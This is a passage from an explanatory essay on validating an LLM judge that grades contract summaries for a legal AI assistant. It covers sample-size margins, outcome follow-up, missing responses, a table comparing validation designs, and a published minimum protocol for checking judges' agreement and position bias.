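Precision depends mainly on the smallest sample, the outcomes the company follows. Even if following an outcome cost four times as much as an expert grade, the company would gain more precision by following 100 more outcomes than by buying 400 more expert grades. The larger samples would help more if expert grades predicted outcomes better. If expert grades predicted outcomes perfectly, the margin would be ±3.3 points, the same as for the expert pass rate.

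With 80 outcomes, an estimate of 62% would have an interval from 53% to 71%, so the company couldn't rule out its advertised figure of about 70%. With 320 outcomes, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 67% and exclude 70%. Even the smaller study would help the company test extrapolation, because the company could estimate the 60-point difference between passed and failed summaries to within about 19 points. That is enough to show that expert approval matters to users, but not to measure precisely how much.

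### Running the study

The calculation assumes that the summaries are unrelated and that the judge's verdict doesn't help predict the outcome once the expert grade is known. If several of the 80 summaries come from the same client, the margin will be wider.

It also requires outcomes for summaries that experts would fail. The company shouldn't send customers work it knows is bad, but it can sample summaries it has already delivered. Experts can grade these after the customers' lawyers have finished using them, without seeing the judge's verdict or the outcome. The company can then warn customers about any serious errors.

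Missing outcomes can weaken a validation more than a small sample does. Suppose 60 of the 80 lawyers respond, and 37 of those 60 relied on the summary. That is 62% of those who responded, but the rate for all 80 could be anywhere from 46% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 20 relied on it. The company should spend money on getting answers from those 20 before it follows any new cases.

A second lawyer should also grade some of the 400 summaries, so the company can separate the judge's errors from the experts' inconsistency. If the two lawyers' grades correlate at 0.80, the judge's correlation of 0.69 with one lawyer implies a correlation of 0.69 / √0.80, or 0.77, with the average grade many lawyers would give. This assumes the judge's errors are uncorrelated with an individual lawyer's errors.

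Casabianca and colleagues use the same idea in a statistic that measures how much a program's scores reduce the error in predicting that average grade, compared with giving every item the same score. They mention a test item that the usual limits would have allowed the program to mark, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no gap in average marks, even though the program's scores reduced the error by only 25%.

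### Which step each design tests

The nested samples measure one version of the assistant on its current workload. They can't show whether lawyers would have done better without it, or whether the next version will be better.

| Design | Step it tests | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement study | Scoring | Expert grades are a sound reference | How the judge's errors differ on new systems |
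| Expert calibration sample | Scoring | Experts grade a random share of the judged items | Results in use, and the next version |
| Judge panel | Part of scoring | The judges' errors are largely unrelated | Errors that all the judges share |
| Planted errors | Scoring | Planted mistakes resemble real ones | How often real mistakes occur, and kinds nobody planted |
| Blinded review with a human-work baseline | Scoring and part of extrapolation | Reviewers apply their normal standards and can't tell who did the work | Whether users save time |
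| Outcome follow-up | Extrapolation | The followed cases are random and few outcomes are missing | What would have happened without the system |
| Randomised trial | Extrapolation and decision | The participants and tasks resemble normal use | Later versions and long-term effects |
| Audits of released changes | Decision | The team picks the audited changes at random | Harm that occurs before the audits detect a problem |

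Generalization doesn't have its own row because it depends on where the items come from in every design. Even a randomised trial in one large law firm might show convincingly that the assistant saves time there and still be a poor guide to its effect in a small firm.

The company doesn't need all eight designs at once. Planting errors takes little work and can rule out a bad judge before any lawyer grades a large sample. A trial makes more sense once the company has a version that experts approve of and a customer has to decide whether to adopt it.

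### A minimum protocol for judges

Norman and colleagues, who compared 21 judges on three benchmarks, propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for developers to follow before they deploy a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far the judge's choices depart from an even split between positions.
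3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, at a temperature of zero and without reusing stored answers.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one based on correct answers.
5. If its reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

All five checks test the scoring step. Kappa and the choice of benchmarks improve an agreement study, while the other checks compare the judge with itself. The protocol doesn't require testing on the developer's own tasks, so a judge could pass on public benchmarks and still misread commercial leases. None of the checks involves an outcome.

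Some of the checks also don't fit the contract judge, which grades one summary at a time and so has no order to swap. The limit on position bias is loose even where it applies, since a judge that picked the first answer 59% of the time would pass.

The protocol has no check for length because the 21 judges showed almost no preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues limit that finding to the one set of instructions they used for comparing pairs. Longer answers tended to rank higher in the medical study described earlier, so a company whose summaries vary in length should test for this separately.

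The protocol is still useful as an initial screen. It requires no new expert grades because public benchmarks already have reference labels, and a judge that reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped isn't worth calibrating for comparisons. Norman and colleagues also warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, so a company that relies on a hosted model should repeat the checks regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

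### When outcomes are too expensive

A developer could object that outcome data are too slow, costly and noisy to require. By the time lawyers have finished with a set of contracts, the company may have replaced the assistant. A lawyer may also rework a good summary because the client wants a different layout, or rely on a bad one because of a deadline.

More ambitious studies quickly require more data. Mondal and Bhardwaj want developers to measure how a system changes people's abilities over time, including after they stop using it, separately for each kind of user and goal. In their hypothetical example, a company considering a coding assistant has to distinguish five groups, from junior engineers to the people who use the finished software. Following just 80 cases in each group would require 400 outcomes and still leave a margin of error of about ±11 points for each group.

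Noise is the least serious part of the objection, because random variation in outcomes only widens the margin, and the calculation already allows for it. Cost depends on the product. If the company's software records how much of each summary a lawyer rewrites, collecting outcomes could be cheaper than paying for expert grades, though somebody would have to check that lawyers who make few edits are relying on the summary. Small samples can also expose large failures. Eighty outcomes can't reliably distinguish 62% from 70%, but if the true rate were 40%, they would almost certainly show that the advertisement was wrong.

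Where the company can't measure outcomes, it can narrow its claim. The judge's verdicts and the 400 expert grades support the claim that qualified lawyers would pass about 70% of the summaries in its current workload, plus or minus about three percentage points. This estimate is useful to a buyer comparing products.

Buyers still need to know about outcomes when the company makes a narrower claim. A law firm that buys the assistant because of the 70% figure has to decide how many hours to set aside for rework. If the company hasn't measured how much rework is needed, the firm will have to find out for itself, and it should start with a few contracts on which a mistake would be easy to fix.
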